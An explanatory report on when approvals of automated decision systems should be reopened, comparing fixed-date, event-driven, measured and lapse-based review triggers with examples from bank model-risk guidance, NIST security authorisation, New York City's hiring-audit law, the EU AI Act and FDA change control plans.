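# Review triggers for approved automated decisions

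## What it means to reopen an approved automated decision

Organisations that use software to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a benefit, usually approve the software before using it. An approval is a recorded decision to allow the use of a system or to let its output about a particular person take effect. It rests on facts that hold at the time, such as test results, a stated purpose and the law. If those facts no longer hold but the approval remains in force, the approval is stale. A review trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires someone to re-examine the approval when the condition is met.

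In a hypothetical example, a lender's credit committee approves a model in January that scores personal loan applications. The lender accepts applicants who score above a cutoff and refuses the rest. The committee has seen tests on two years of past applicants, and its approval covers only loan applications and lasts one year. By October, the model's code hasn't changed, but the approval is close to expiring. A competitor has left the market, and its younger customers, many with short credit histories, are now applying to this lender. The credit-card team, which had no part in the approval, has also begun using the score to set limits on existing customers' cards.

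### Evidence, time and context

The new applicants weaken the committee's evidence. Its tests measured how well the score separated good borrowers from bad among past applicants, few of whom had short credit histories. The model may work well on the new applicants, but nobody at the lender knows whether it does. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a paper on validating AI agents, uses the term "evidence decay" when a claim made at release goes stale even though the system never fails a release-time test. The underlying change, whether in a system's inputs or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, is usually called drift, and a lender can track it statistically. American bank regulators expect similar monitoring. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes monitoring as a check on whether a model still performs as expected given changes in clients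 and market conditions, among other things, although the guidance sets no enforceable standard.

A decision can also be reopened because a set date has arrived, since things may have changed without anyone noticing. In January the committee could not list everything that might go wrong, so it limited how long it would rely on what it knew. Security officials do the same with computer systems. Under the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) from NIST, the US standards agency, the official who authorises a system sets a date on which the authorisation expires, unless the system has moved to continuous monitoring.

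The card team has made a context change, which is a change in who uses a system, on whom, for what or under which law, while the software stays the same. The score could remain as accurate for loan applicants as before and still be a poor guide to how much revolving credit an existing customer can carry. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* describes systems that stay approved and on the risk register while their practical role changes, for example when staff start ranking documents with a tool that the company adopted to summarise them.

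Some rules already call for a new review after this sort of change. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, federal departments should treat an existing system as new if they change the population of clients it affects or use it to deliver a related service. Routine maintenance and security patches do not make a system new. In the European Union, according to *Update Opacity* (2026), changing the intended purpose of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks the system against the AI Act.

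The grounds for review overlap. The younger applicants came without any action by the lender, but if it had launched a student loan, their arrival would have been the result of a context change. In practice, the grounds differ in who can notice the problem. A program that compares this month's applications with last year's will detect the younger applicants, but it will miss the card team because existing cardholders never appear among the applications. A review in January would find both problems, but three months late.

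### The system and the person

A lender might reopen its approval of a model or a decision it has already made using that model. Suppose the lender finds in October that the model underrates people with short credit histories, and withdraws it. A woman the lender refused in March using the model remains refused. Withdrawing the model stops new scores, but her refusal is a separate record, and nobody has been told to reopen it.

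The withdrawal also doesn't settle what the right decision about her would have been. The flaw may have lowered her score without moving it across the cutoff, so someone has to score her again or read the application. Correcting errors in the other direction is harder, because a borrower who should never have had the loan may have spent the money. Before any of this, the lender has to find the affected cases. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), a proposal about how firms vet merchants, makes this a separate step. When a source of evidence needs correction, the firm identifies the decisions that depended on it, refreshes or restricts the affected uses, and keeps the old record separate from the new evidence. A lender that kept the scores but threw away the inputs and the model version could not identify the affected decisions.

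Conversely, the woman may complain, win and get her loan while the model goes on misjudging applicants like her. To address both problems, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) propose in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that an institution write a "Validity Case" for each consequential claim its system makes about people. The document would name who can suspend use and state how the institution will reconsider affected records and decisions. If a defect were systemic, the institution would have to reopen similar cases. They note that the proposal's effectiveness still needs empirical evaluation.

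An Australian case shows the difference between pausing an automated system and reopening its past decisions. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, agencies used an automated system to penalise job seekers on income support who had not met their obligations. A law of April 2022 required officials to exercise discretion before reducing or cancelling a payment. The software was not changed, and Information Age reported that it kept cancelling payments as soon as an officer recorded a failure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) investigated this mismatch and, according to Austaxpolicy's summary, found the cancellations unlawful. *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings* (2025), a statement by the welfare charity Brotherhood of St. Laurence, reports at least 964 cancelled payments between April 2022 and July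 2024, and 45 more after the government had introduced a pause. Even if the pause had stopped every new cancellation, it would not have restored the payments already cancelled.

### The parts of a trigger

"We will look at the model again if our applicants change" is an intention. It becomes a review trigger when the lender has settled six matters in advance, which for the invented case might look like this:

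| Part | The lender's rule |
|---|---|
| Condition | More than a quarter of a month's applicants have under two years of credit history |
| Detector | A program that runs on the first of each month |
| Person who must act | The head of model validation, or a named deputy |
| Deadline | Thirty days from the alert |
| Interim state | The model may still accept applicants; staff decide every case it would refuse |
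| Reach | New applications, and all refusals since the share of short histories began to rise |

The condition is the part that published rules cover best. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, takes effect in May 2027 and lists events that should prompt a model review: a new or modified model, a breach of performance, a significant change in data, and a scheduled periodic review. Each institution must still decide whether a change is large enough to require review, which is the test of materiality. The lender has set that threshold at "a quarter".

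Often one person or tool detects a trigger event and someone else must act on it, so a trigger can fail if the notification never arrives. Under the NIST framework, staff or automated tools notify the authorising official that a trigger event has occurred, and the official must then review the system. The official may also decide on a review unprompted. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers when evaluators should examine AI developers, points out that event-based assessments need reliable notification from the developer being examined. The lender has the same difficulty with its card team, which knows about the new use, likes the results, and has little reason to report itself.

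In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman (2026) draws on aviation software certification to argue that a document governing an AI system should state which events end its validity, when it expires regardless of events, and who is responsible for starting the review. Zietsman is promoting his own framework, though the list seems sensible. It does not cover what the system may do during the review or what happens to people it has already made decisions about.

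The interim state is what the system may do between the firing of the trigger and the end of the review. The lender could let the model run as before, restrict it or switch it off. The Federal Reserve guidance covers a similar case, in which an urgent business need leads a firm to use a model before its validation is complete, and suggests limits on use or closer monitoring. When a required source has gone stale, *Distance from the Truth* would have the firm fall back on an alternative it approved beforehand, place a hold of limited scope, or treat the case as stale or unknown. Choosing the interim state in advance is attractive because, once the alert has come in, the managers whose targets depend on the model will be among those arguing about whether to restrict it.

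Reach is whether the result of the review applies only to future cases or also to past ones. If the lender's rule had not specified reach, the most likely reading would be that the result applied only to future cases, and the March refusal would stand.

### Dates, events and human attention

A scheduled review falls due on a set date, while an event-driven review falls due when a specified event occurs. Security authorisation calls these "time-driven" and "event-driven". The lender's rule about short credit histories is a measured trigger, meaning an event-driven trigger that fires when a monitored statistic crosses a threshold. A rule that reopened the approval whenever a second department adopted the score would also be event-driven, but it would not be a measured trigger because it involves no statistic.

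Organisations can require reviews both on a schedule and after particular events. Canadian federal departments complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire, to rate the impact of an automated system. The published answers must be reviewed on a schedule and after changes to the system's functionality or scope. The scheduled date can then serve as a backstop date, the latest date by which a review must happen if no event has prompted one.

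These definitions determine when a review is due. There are separate choices about how people find out that it is due and what happens if nobody notices, and the options vary widely in how much they rely on human attention.

The lender might put a reminder in the head of validation's calendar for early January. If she has left the company, or is busy and dismisses the reminder, the model keeps running under a stale approval and nobody downstream can tell. With an automatic alert, nobody has to remember to check, because the monthly program compares the applicants and sends a message when the share passes a quarter. A person must still read the message and act on it, and someone must maintain the program, since a broken monitor sends no messages and neither does a working one in a month with nothing to report.

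A lapse is the automatic end of an approval that nobody has renewed. The model stops scoring applicants on the anniversary of its approval unless the committee has renewed it. If the committee forgets, the lender loses business and applicants may well have to wait, but none are scored under a stale approval. Zietsman contrasts aviation certification tools with AI governance documents. When a tool's operating environment changes, its qualification is invalid until the certification applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. AI governance documents, he argues, stay valid indefinitely unless somebody objects.

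Even letting an approval lapse takes some attention. An engineer has to build the stop into the software, because an expiry date recorded only in the committee's minutes will not stop the system. Mukundan and colleagues similarly argue that a limit on use recorded only in technical documentation may have little effect on what staff do with an output. The committee can also renew the approval without reading anything.

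When an approval lapses, some of the evidence behind it can remain valid. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes giving each piece of evidence its own expiry and a list of what it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. Under this scheme, the January loan tests would remain valid despite the card team's new use, and the lender would see that it had no evidence about card limits. The paper describes the scheme as a specification without empirical validation.

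### Five views on when to reopen

Opinion on when an organisation should reopen an approval falls into five views.

- Review on fixed dates: every approval gets a review date, because a date works even when nobody has foreseen what will go wrong.
- Review on specified events: the organisation names in advance the changes that matter, such as a new use or a new law, and leaves the approval alone until one of them occurs.
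- Review on measured change: monitored statistics determine when a system needs another look, since the data may move before anyone reports a problem.
- Automatic lapse: every approval ends on a set date unless someone takes the trouble to renew it.
- Review only on appeal: an approved decision stays closed until the person it affects challenges it.

These approaches differ on three questions, one of which is whether people will remember to check. Advocates of lapse assume that they mostly will not. A plain review date works only if someone acts on it, and an appeal works only if the affected person knows there is something to contest.

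Each kind of review trigger has drawbacks. With fixed dates, reviewers spend time on systems that have not changed, and if reviews happen every January, a problem that begins in February can wait almost a year. A list of events includes only what someone thought of in advance, and a monitor responds only to what it measures. People who would leave decisions closed also object that reopening them burdens those who have arranged their lives around an answer they believed was final.

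None of the five views by itself settles whether anything happens once a trigger fires. If the lender's October alert leads to a meeting in December and the model keeps running unchanged, the applicants refused in the meantime are in the same position as if there had been no trigger.

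## Review on fixed dates

The main argument for fixed dates is that the lender's loan model comes up for review in January even if no monitoring program has raised an alert and the card team has not reported its new use of the score.

The staff who work with a model every day may not reliably report problems with it. In its guidance on model risk, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011), which supervises national banks in the United States, warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that works to their advantage, and that they tend to examine only the parts of a model that affect their own measured performance or pay. The card team fits this description well.

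A fixed date also prompts a review when nothing else does. The OCC regarded validation, the work of checking that a model performs as expected, as an important safeguard in good economic times, when banks' loss estimates can become too optimistic and recent data may show little sign of stress. After three years of low defaults, the lender has no event to respond to and no statistic out of range. At the scheduled January review, a reviewer can still ask who uses the score now and find that the card team does, even if nobody had listed use by another department as a trigger.

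Fixed dates also make the work easier to budget. Suppose the lender has forty models and each review takes three weeks. Yearly reviews then need 120 weeks of work, or between two and three full-time people, and the head of validation can request those staff in advance. Reviews triggered by events tend to come in clusters. For example, a recession would change the applicants for every loan product at once.

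An outsider can easily check whether a fixed-date review took place. A bank examiner only has to compare the date of the last review with today's date. To enforce a rule that calls for review after a "significant change", the examiner has to find out what changed and then argue about whether it was significant. But a date on a report doesn't show that the review was good. The OCC's guidance allowed a periodic review to end by simply affirming earlier validation work, which a hurried reviewer could do without examining that work closely.

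### The yearly review in American banks

Under the 2011 guidance, which the OCC developed with the Federal Reserve, banks were to review each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted", to determine whether it was working as intended and whether the existing validation was enough. The OCC also called it generally good practice to fully validate every model "at some fixed interval", but didn't specify the interval. Full validation is a much larger job than the annual review. It covers the model's design and the evidence behind it, the monitoring of the model in use, and a comparison of its outputs with actual outcomes.

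Some banks confused the lighter yearly review with full validation. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), a bulletin for community banks (defined there as those with up to $30 billion in assets), acknowledged that people had read the "fixed interval" for validation as a year. Even small banks with simple operations had carried out full validation annually, or had set up in-house modelling teams in case of trouble with a supplier's model. The OCC said its guidance did not require annual validation, and promised not to give a community bank negative feedback solely for the frequency or scope of its validation if the bank had set these reasonably in light of its risks. The bulletin did not mention the yearly review, which stayed in the guidance for another six months.

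On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. In the new text, they accept that the timing and frequency of validation will vary with a model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, the limits of the data and other practical constraints. *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a comparison of the two versions by the consultancy Patomak, lists the annual review among the deletions.

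The agencies cited fifteen years of supervisory experience, feedback from the industry and advances in modelling as their reasons. They argued that a practice that suits one bank may be wrong for another, and that a bank with a handful of moderately complex models shouldn't have to review them on the same cycle as a large bank. That seems fair, but neither the 2025 bulletin nor the 2026 guidance gives figures for what yearly reviews cost or how many faults they caught, so an outsider can't tell what banks lose by dropping them.

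Much of the older approach remains. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it, compare its outputs with real outcomes and monitor it in use. If a bank extends a model beyond its original application, sound practice includes considering further analysis of the new use, a step the lender's card team skipped. Even a model that a bank considers immaterial may need monitoring in case it becomes material. The agencies also suggest that users benefit from "periodically reviewing relevance", but they don't specify an interval.

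Because the guidance is not enforceable, the lender would not face supervisory criticism merely for missing a January review. The agencies may still act against a violation of law, or against unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies explain that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". That is an odd reason to leave them out of rules on review, since systems that change rapidly ordinarily need more frequent review. For now, each bank has to choose its own controls for these systems. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies planned to request information on how banks use AI, including both excluded kinds. It also rescinded the OCC's 1997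 guidance on credit scoring models, the type of model that the lender uses.

### From every three years to every week

Critics of fixed-date review in federal computer security complained that it was too slow. Circular A-130, a policy of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), required agencies to reauthorise each information system every three years or after a significant change. The rule was 14 years old in 2014, according to GovInfoSecurity's *Abolishing the Triennial Security Reauthorization Rule*. By then OMB had told agencies they no longer needed a separate three-year reauthorisation if they monitored their systems and made authorisation decisions on an ongoing basis.

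NIST's *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014) keeps scheduled reviews and adds reviews triggered by events. Each agency decides how often its authorising officials must look at the latest security information. In one example, they do so weekly for high-impact systems, every two weeks for moderate-impact ones and monthly for the rest. Certain events also require an immediate review. These include a new threat, a new mission for the system, a breach of a set threshold and the arrival of a new authorising official.

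Replacing the three-year rule increased the number of scheduled reviews. In the example, a high-impact system that used to be reviewed once in three years would be reviewed weekly, or about 156 times in the same period. These weekly reviews are less thorough than the "zero-base review" the agency carries out before a system first goes into operation, which assesses every security control from scratch. In a weekly review, the official reads a report from a monitoring tool and decides whether the risk is still acceptable. A full reauthorisation typically follows only when an event has pushed the risk above what the agency tolerates. Staff still assess individual controls at set intervals, but the agency doesn't schedule a complete re-examination, the kind of review most likely to find a problem that nobody had listed.

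Even "continuous" monitoring runs on a schedule. As Dempsey and colleagues point out, data collection happens at discrete intervals however frequent it is.

They also set conditions for leaving the old cycle. The system must have passed its initial zero-base review, and the agency must have a programme that monitors every security control at the planned frequency. For moderate- and high-impact systems, someone independent must produce or analyse the monitoring information. The agency may remove an authorisation's end date only when the monitoring is robust enough to support decisions in near real time. The switch would not be practical if staff still did much of the monitoring by hand. Agencies were slow to switch, and Ross told GovInfoSecurity that they had been "a little bit hesitant" to leave the three-year process.

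The approach is still in place. In 2019 NIST noted that it had moved the material from Dempsey and colleagues into the second revision of its Risk Management Framework.

Bank regulators thought a fixed review cycle was too burdensome for small banks, while security officials thought it left systems unexamined for too long. Both objected to a uniform interval, and neither objection shows that an organisation can do without review dates. A federal agency had to build its monitoring before it could drop the three-year cycle, whereas the guidance that let banks choose their own timing recommends monitoring but doesn't require it.

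### Rules that still set a date

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers who use automated employment decision tools to have an independent auditor check them for bias every year, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains. The law defines these tools as software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. Employers must also publish a summary of the latest audit and tell candidates in New York City that they use the tool. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

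The auditor calculates how often the tool selects or favours people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and compares the groups using an "impact ratio". If a tool advances 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment regulators use a rule of thumb that a ratio under 0.8 may indicate discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

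A yearly audit will also miss problems outside its required measures unless the auditor is free to look for them. An auditor who calculates only impact ratios for sex, race and ethnicity will not learn whether the tool has begun to disadvantage older applicants, or whether the people it picks do the job well.

Illinois's SB 315 calls for yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, starting in 2028. It is not yet clear whether those audits will take place, and Congress may intervene first. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, released in June 2026, that would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws that "specifically regulate the development" of AI models. The Illinois audit requirement could well fall under that wording.

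The rules for federal agencies' own use of AI have loosened in much the same way as those for banks. In March 2024, OMB required a human review, at least once a year and after significant modifications, of AI that affected people's rights or safety. Its replacement memorandum of April 2025 drops the yearly minimum and calls for "periodic human review", where feasible, of AI it terms high-impact.

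### Whether yearly audits take place

Local Law 144 is the best test among these rules, because employers have to publish the result. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) provides an early count. In October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending at most thirty minutes on each. The researchers drew the sample at random from a list of 511 employers, most of which had hired recent Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs.

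| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Wright and colleagues explain why this does not establish a compliance rate of about 5 per cent. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and outsiders cannot see how. A missing report might mean that the employer uses no such tool, that it considers its tool exempt, or that it has broken the law. The public cannot tell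 which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

Of the 26 employers that replied to written inquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. That may be an effect of the law that a count of audit reports would miss.

The 18 published reports included duplicates, because some employers had posted the same document as their software vendor. The 13 distinct reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. The researchers could not tell whether the tools were unbiased or whether employers with worse results had withheld them for fear of being sued.

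The study can also show whether an employer had posted a first audit, but it provides little evidence on whether employers keep to a yearly cycle. It took place so soon after the law came into force that few employers, if any, had reached the date for a second audit. A later, wider search by Gerchick and co-authors (2025) had found 44 public audit reports by early November 2024, covering 116 separate audits. That is a small total for a city of New York's size, though again nobody knows how many there should have been.

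The New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, then examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, a period long enough for second audits to fall due. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper. These involved issues such as audit quality, auditor independence and public posting.

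No court or agency has confirmed the 17 potential violations, and one company may account for several of them. The sample also leaves out employers who never published an audit, because the department took the 32 names from lists of companies that had.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the Comptroller's report on how the law was enforced. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account is detailed. The department responsible for the law did not routinely monitor whether employers met the annual audit requirement or identify the dates of their audits, even though checking an annual deadline only requires comparing two dates.

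### Is the calendar at fault?

Defenders of fixed dates can reply that New York never really tried them. The city waited for complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 information line to report problems with hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Applicants were also unlikely to complain about a missing audit if they didn't know that software had assessed them.

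Other critics blame the law's scope. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University who has written a book on hiring algorithms, told SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, that the law was "absolutely toothless" because employers have wide discretion over whether to comply. An event-driven rule that gave employers the same discretion would have the same weakness.

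Sources disagree about whether the law lets the department investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues write that it does not, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely used this power. The department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the second claim is hard to accept fully because the department had looked so little.

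Banking offers some support for defenders of fixed-date reviews. Bank examiners inspect records and give feedback, and in 2025 the OCC complained that small banks had validated their models more often than the guidance called for. This suggests that organisations carry out scheduled reviews, even too many, when they expect someone to check. The evidence is thin because the OCC did not count the banks concerned, and it doesn't show that the extra reviews found anything.

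If a fixed date needs an enforcer, however, somebody still has to notice that the date has passed. In New York City, that would require a list of the tools in use and the date of each one's last audit. The city has no central repository of audit reports, and employers decide for themselves whether they belong on such a list.

Some of this may change. The law is still in force, and Cunningham and Witt (2026) include the Comptroller's findings among three developments that employers should watch. The department has accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and has agreed to monitor the annual audits. It also has more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their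 automated hiring tools.

The department declined to set up a process for finding non-compliance that nobody has complained about. It can now check whether an employer that posted an audit last year has posted another, but it has no earlier date to check against for an employer that has never posted one.

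## Review when a specified event occurs

Reviewing a model only when a specified event occurs focuses the work on models where something has changed. If ten of the lender's forty models change in a year, reviewing only those ten takes 30 weeks of work instead of 120, and the reviewers can use some of the time saved to examine each one more thoroughly.

Event-driven reviews can also start sooner. If a new use reopens the approval, a review is due as soon as the card team starts using the score, even if that is the day after the January review. A reviewer who opens the file because of the card team also knows to start by asking whether a loan score can set card limits, which a reviewer with a standard January checklist may never ask.

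All of this depends on having the right events on the list, and on somebody reporting them.

### Events that belong on the list

An approval can become out of date when the system changes, a component from a supplier changes, the organisation changes how it uses the system, the law changes, or the system causes or nearly causes harm.

Changes to the system can be technical or organizational. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), an issue paper for the think tank CERRE, sorts them by where they occur. An engineer can retrain the model, connect it to new tools or data, or loosen a safety filter. A manager can change who oversees the system or who monitors it after release. Lists of triggers could easily omit management changes because they involve no engineering work. Yet removing the person who checks the output can change what happens to people as much as retraining does.

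Suppliers matter because many organisations build their tools on a model rented from an AI company, which can replace the model and keep its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of the AI developer DeepSeek, which kept the identifier "deepseek-chat" while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A customer who reviewed once a year would have looked at one or two of them. A model of the same name may also behave differently if the customer changes hosts. For example, Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with a content filter that is on by default and that OpenAI's own service does not apply.

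The card team's use of the loan score is an example of a changed use. A change in the law can be just as hard to detect from inside the system, as the cancelled Australian welfare payments showed.

New York's RAISE Act gives large developers of frontier AI models 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California's SB 53 gives them 15 days, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). The study, which covers how regulators treat AI systems that companies use only in-house, notes that incident reports capture failures but not the operations that led up to them. Incidents are therefore a poor trigger for review on their own, and by the time one occurs, someone may already have been harmed. Listing them is still useful because an incident can reopen an approval when nobody reported an earlier event.

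Different groups learn of these events first. Engineers know about code changes, suppliers about changes to their components, business teams about new uses, and lawyers about new statutes, while complaints staff often hear about incidents first. A validation team that keeps a list of triggers depends on all five groups to report when a trigger has occurred.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

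The EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system when it undergoes a "substantial modification". High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Before putting one on the market, the provider, usually the company that developed it, must complete a conformity assessment. This assessment covers the Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, and it applies to a stated intended purpose. It becomes the baseline for judging later changes.

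Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification, and applying it to a change takes up to three steps.

1. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in its original assessment? If so, the change is not a substantial modification.
2. If not, does the change affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements? If so, it is substantial.
3. If compliance is unaffected, does the change alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system? If so, it is substantial for that reason.

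Article 43(4), as shown on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the modified system stays with its current user. The new assessment may not have to repeat every test. Schnurr notes that the Commission's general guide to product rules does not ask manufacturers to retest aspects that a modification leaves unchanged.

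If an employer substantially modifies a hiring tool it has bought, the employer becomes the provider of the modified tool and becomes responsible for the assessment. The original provider then has to cooperate, for instance by supplying information, but the Act doesn't appear to require the employer to tell the original provider about the change.

The Act is unclear about which changes require a new assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which reproduces part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. Article 3(23) requires that the change actually affect compliance. The two texts therefore suggest different answers when an employer's IT department upgrades an operating system without changing any outputs.

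In one of the harder cases Schnurr describes, a company retrains its hiring model on the latest twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. In another, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside its tool with a newer version that predicts noticeably better or worse. Either change might be routine maintenance or a substantial modification. The Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines in June 2026, and Schnurr recommends that they list changes that do and do not qualify as substantial modifications. Officials who work on EU medical device rules have already published worked examples of this kind, with a flowchart.

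These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed the high-risk duties, which had been due to start in August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

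As originally enacted, Article 111(2) of the EU AI Act exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. The Omnibus clarified the scope of this exemption. The exemption is itself an event-driven rule, since a significant design change ends it. This gives the vendor of an old system a reason to leave the design alone, even where an update would improve it.

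### Changes approved in advance

The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, because requiring a new assessment for every update would lead providers to stop updating or to assess constantly. Changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The idea is that the provider has already assessed the whole range within which the system may change. A change outside that range can still require a new assessment.

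Schnurr points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broad to make the first assessment. A broad assessment should mean more work at the start, because the provider has to show that every permitted version complies, but fewer reviews afterwards. A narrow one leaves more work for later, some of which may fall on customers who modify the system.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses a similar device called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to go back to the agency before selling the new version. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a plan for future changes along with the device itself. Changes that follow the plan then need no new submission. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides a plan for AI software into three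 parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, including what data it will use, how it will retrain the model, what results the new version must achieve and how users will receive it.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, singly and together, and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

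A hypothetical device looks for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays of adults. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model on images from new makes of scanner and release the retrained version to hospitals without a new submission, provided that it still finds at least 92 per cent of the cases in a fixed test set. If the manufacturer wants the device to read children's X-rays, the ordinary rules on new submissions apply, because the plan did not describe that change in advance.

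The FDA added the impact assessment later. *Update Opacity* describes an earlier FDA framework with only two parts, which specified the expected changes and the method for making them. The impact assessment requires the manufacturer to consider how several permitted changes might combine.

FDA staff read the plan before they authorise the device, so someone outside the company has agreed in advance which changes are minor enough to go ahead. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the provider of a hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. It writes its own list of permitted changes and checks its later changes against that list.

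Even a carefully drawn plan covers only one product. Schnurr imagines a hospital in which system A estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and system C uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The maker of system A recalibrates it under a declared plan, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the maker of system C validated it on the old estimates, so its alarms may get worse even though system C itself has not changed. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. A hospital that wanted a review in such a case would need its own trigger, such as any change to a system whose output another system uses.

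### Changes in risk

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation must write a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way likely to pose a high risk to people. The assessment describes the planned use, the risks and the safeguards. Article 35(11) requires the organisation to review, where necessary, whether its practice still matches the assessment. It must do so at least when the risk changes, whether or not anyone has modified the software.

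Article 35(11) covers many changes of context, because a new purpose, a new group of people or the loss of a human check can each change the risk. It has applied since 2018, and the duty falls on the organisation that decides how to use the data, which is usually the one that knows when the use has changed. The rule's weakness is that it doesn't specify how large the change in risk must be or how soon the review must follow.

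The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models, which could pose what the Act calls systemic risk, write a Model Report that includes their justification for considering the risks acceptable. A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". As Kwon and Casper explain, the report must be updated when the model's capabilities change materially. The code's examples include giving the model access to more tools or more computing power when it answers.

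The code usefully accounts for models becoming more dangerous without retraining. A chatbot that gains the ability to run programs on a company's servers can do things that its original evaluators had no reason to test. However, Kwon and Casper note that the code requires detailed Model Reports only when a company places a model on the market. If the company uses a model only in-house, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes, which will not cover what the model can now do.

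### A hiring tool that starts rejecting people

An example shows how differently these rules work. A retailer in the EU uses a vendor's tool to rank applicants for shop jobs. A recruiter reads the applications in the order the tool suggests and decides whom to interview. One Monday, the human resources department switches on a setting that emails a rejection to anyone who scores below 40 out of 100, without any member of staff seeing the application. The vendor hasn't changed the code. An applicant who scores 38 that Monday would have scored the same the Friday before, but a recruiter might then have read her application and noticed ten years of shop work under an unfamiliar job title.

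Suppose first that the AI Act's high-risk duties apply and the grace period does not cover the tool. If the vendor's original assessment covered automatic rejection, the Act does not require a new one, because the retailer has only used an option the vendor foresaw. The assessment quite possibly did cover it, since the vendor built the setting. If the assessment covered only ranking for a human reader, two questions remain.

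One question is whether the tool's purpose has changed. Ranking applicants and rejecting them both come under recruitment, a single entry on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Schnurr thinks a change from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial, but finds it ambiguous whether an expansion within the same use is.

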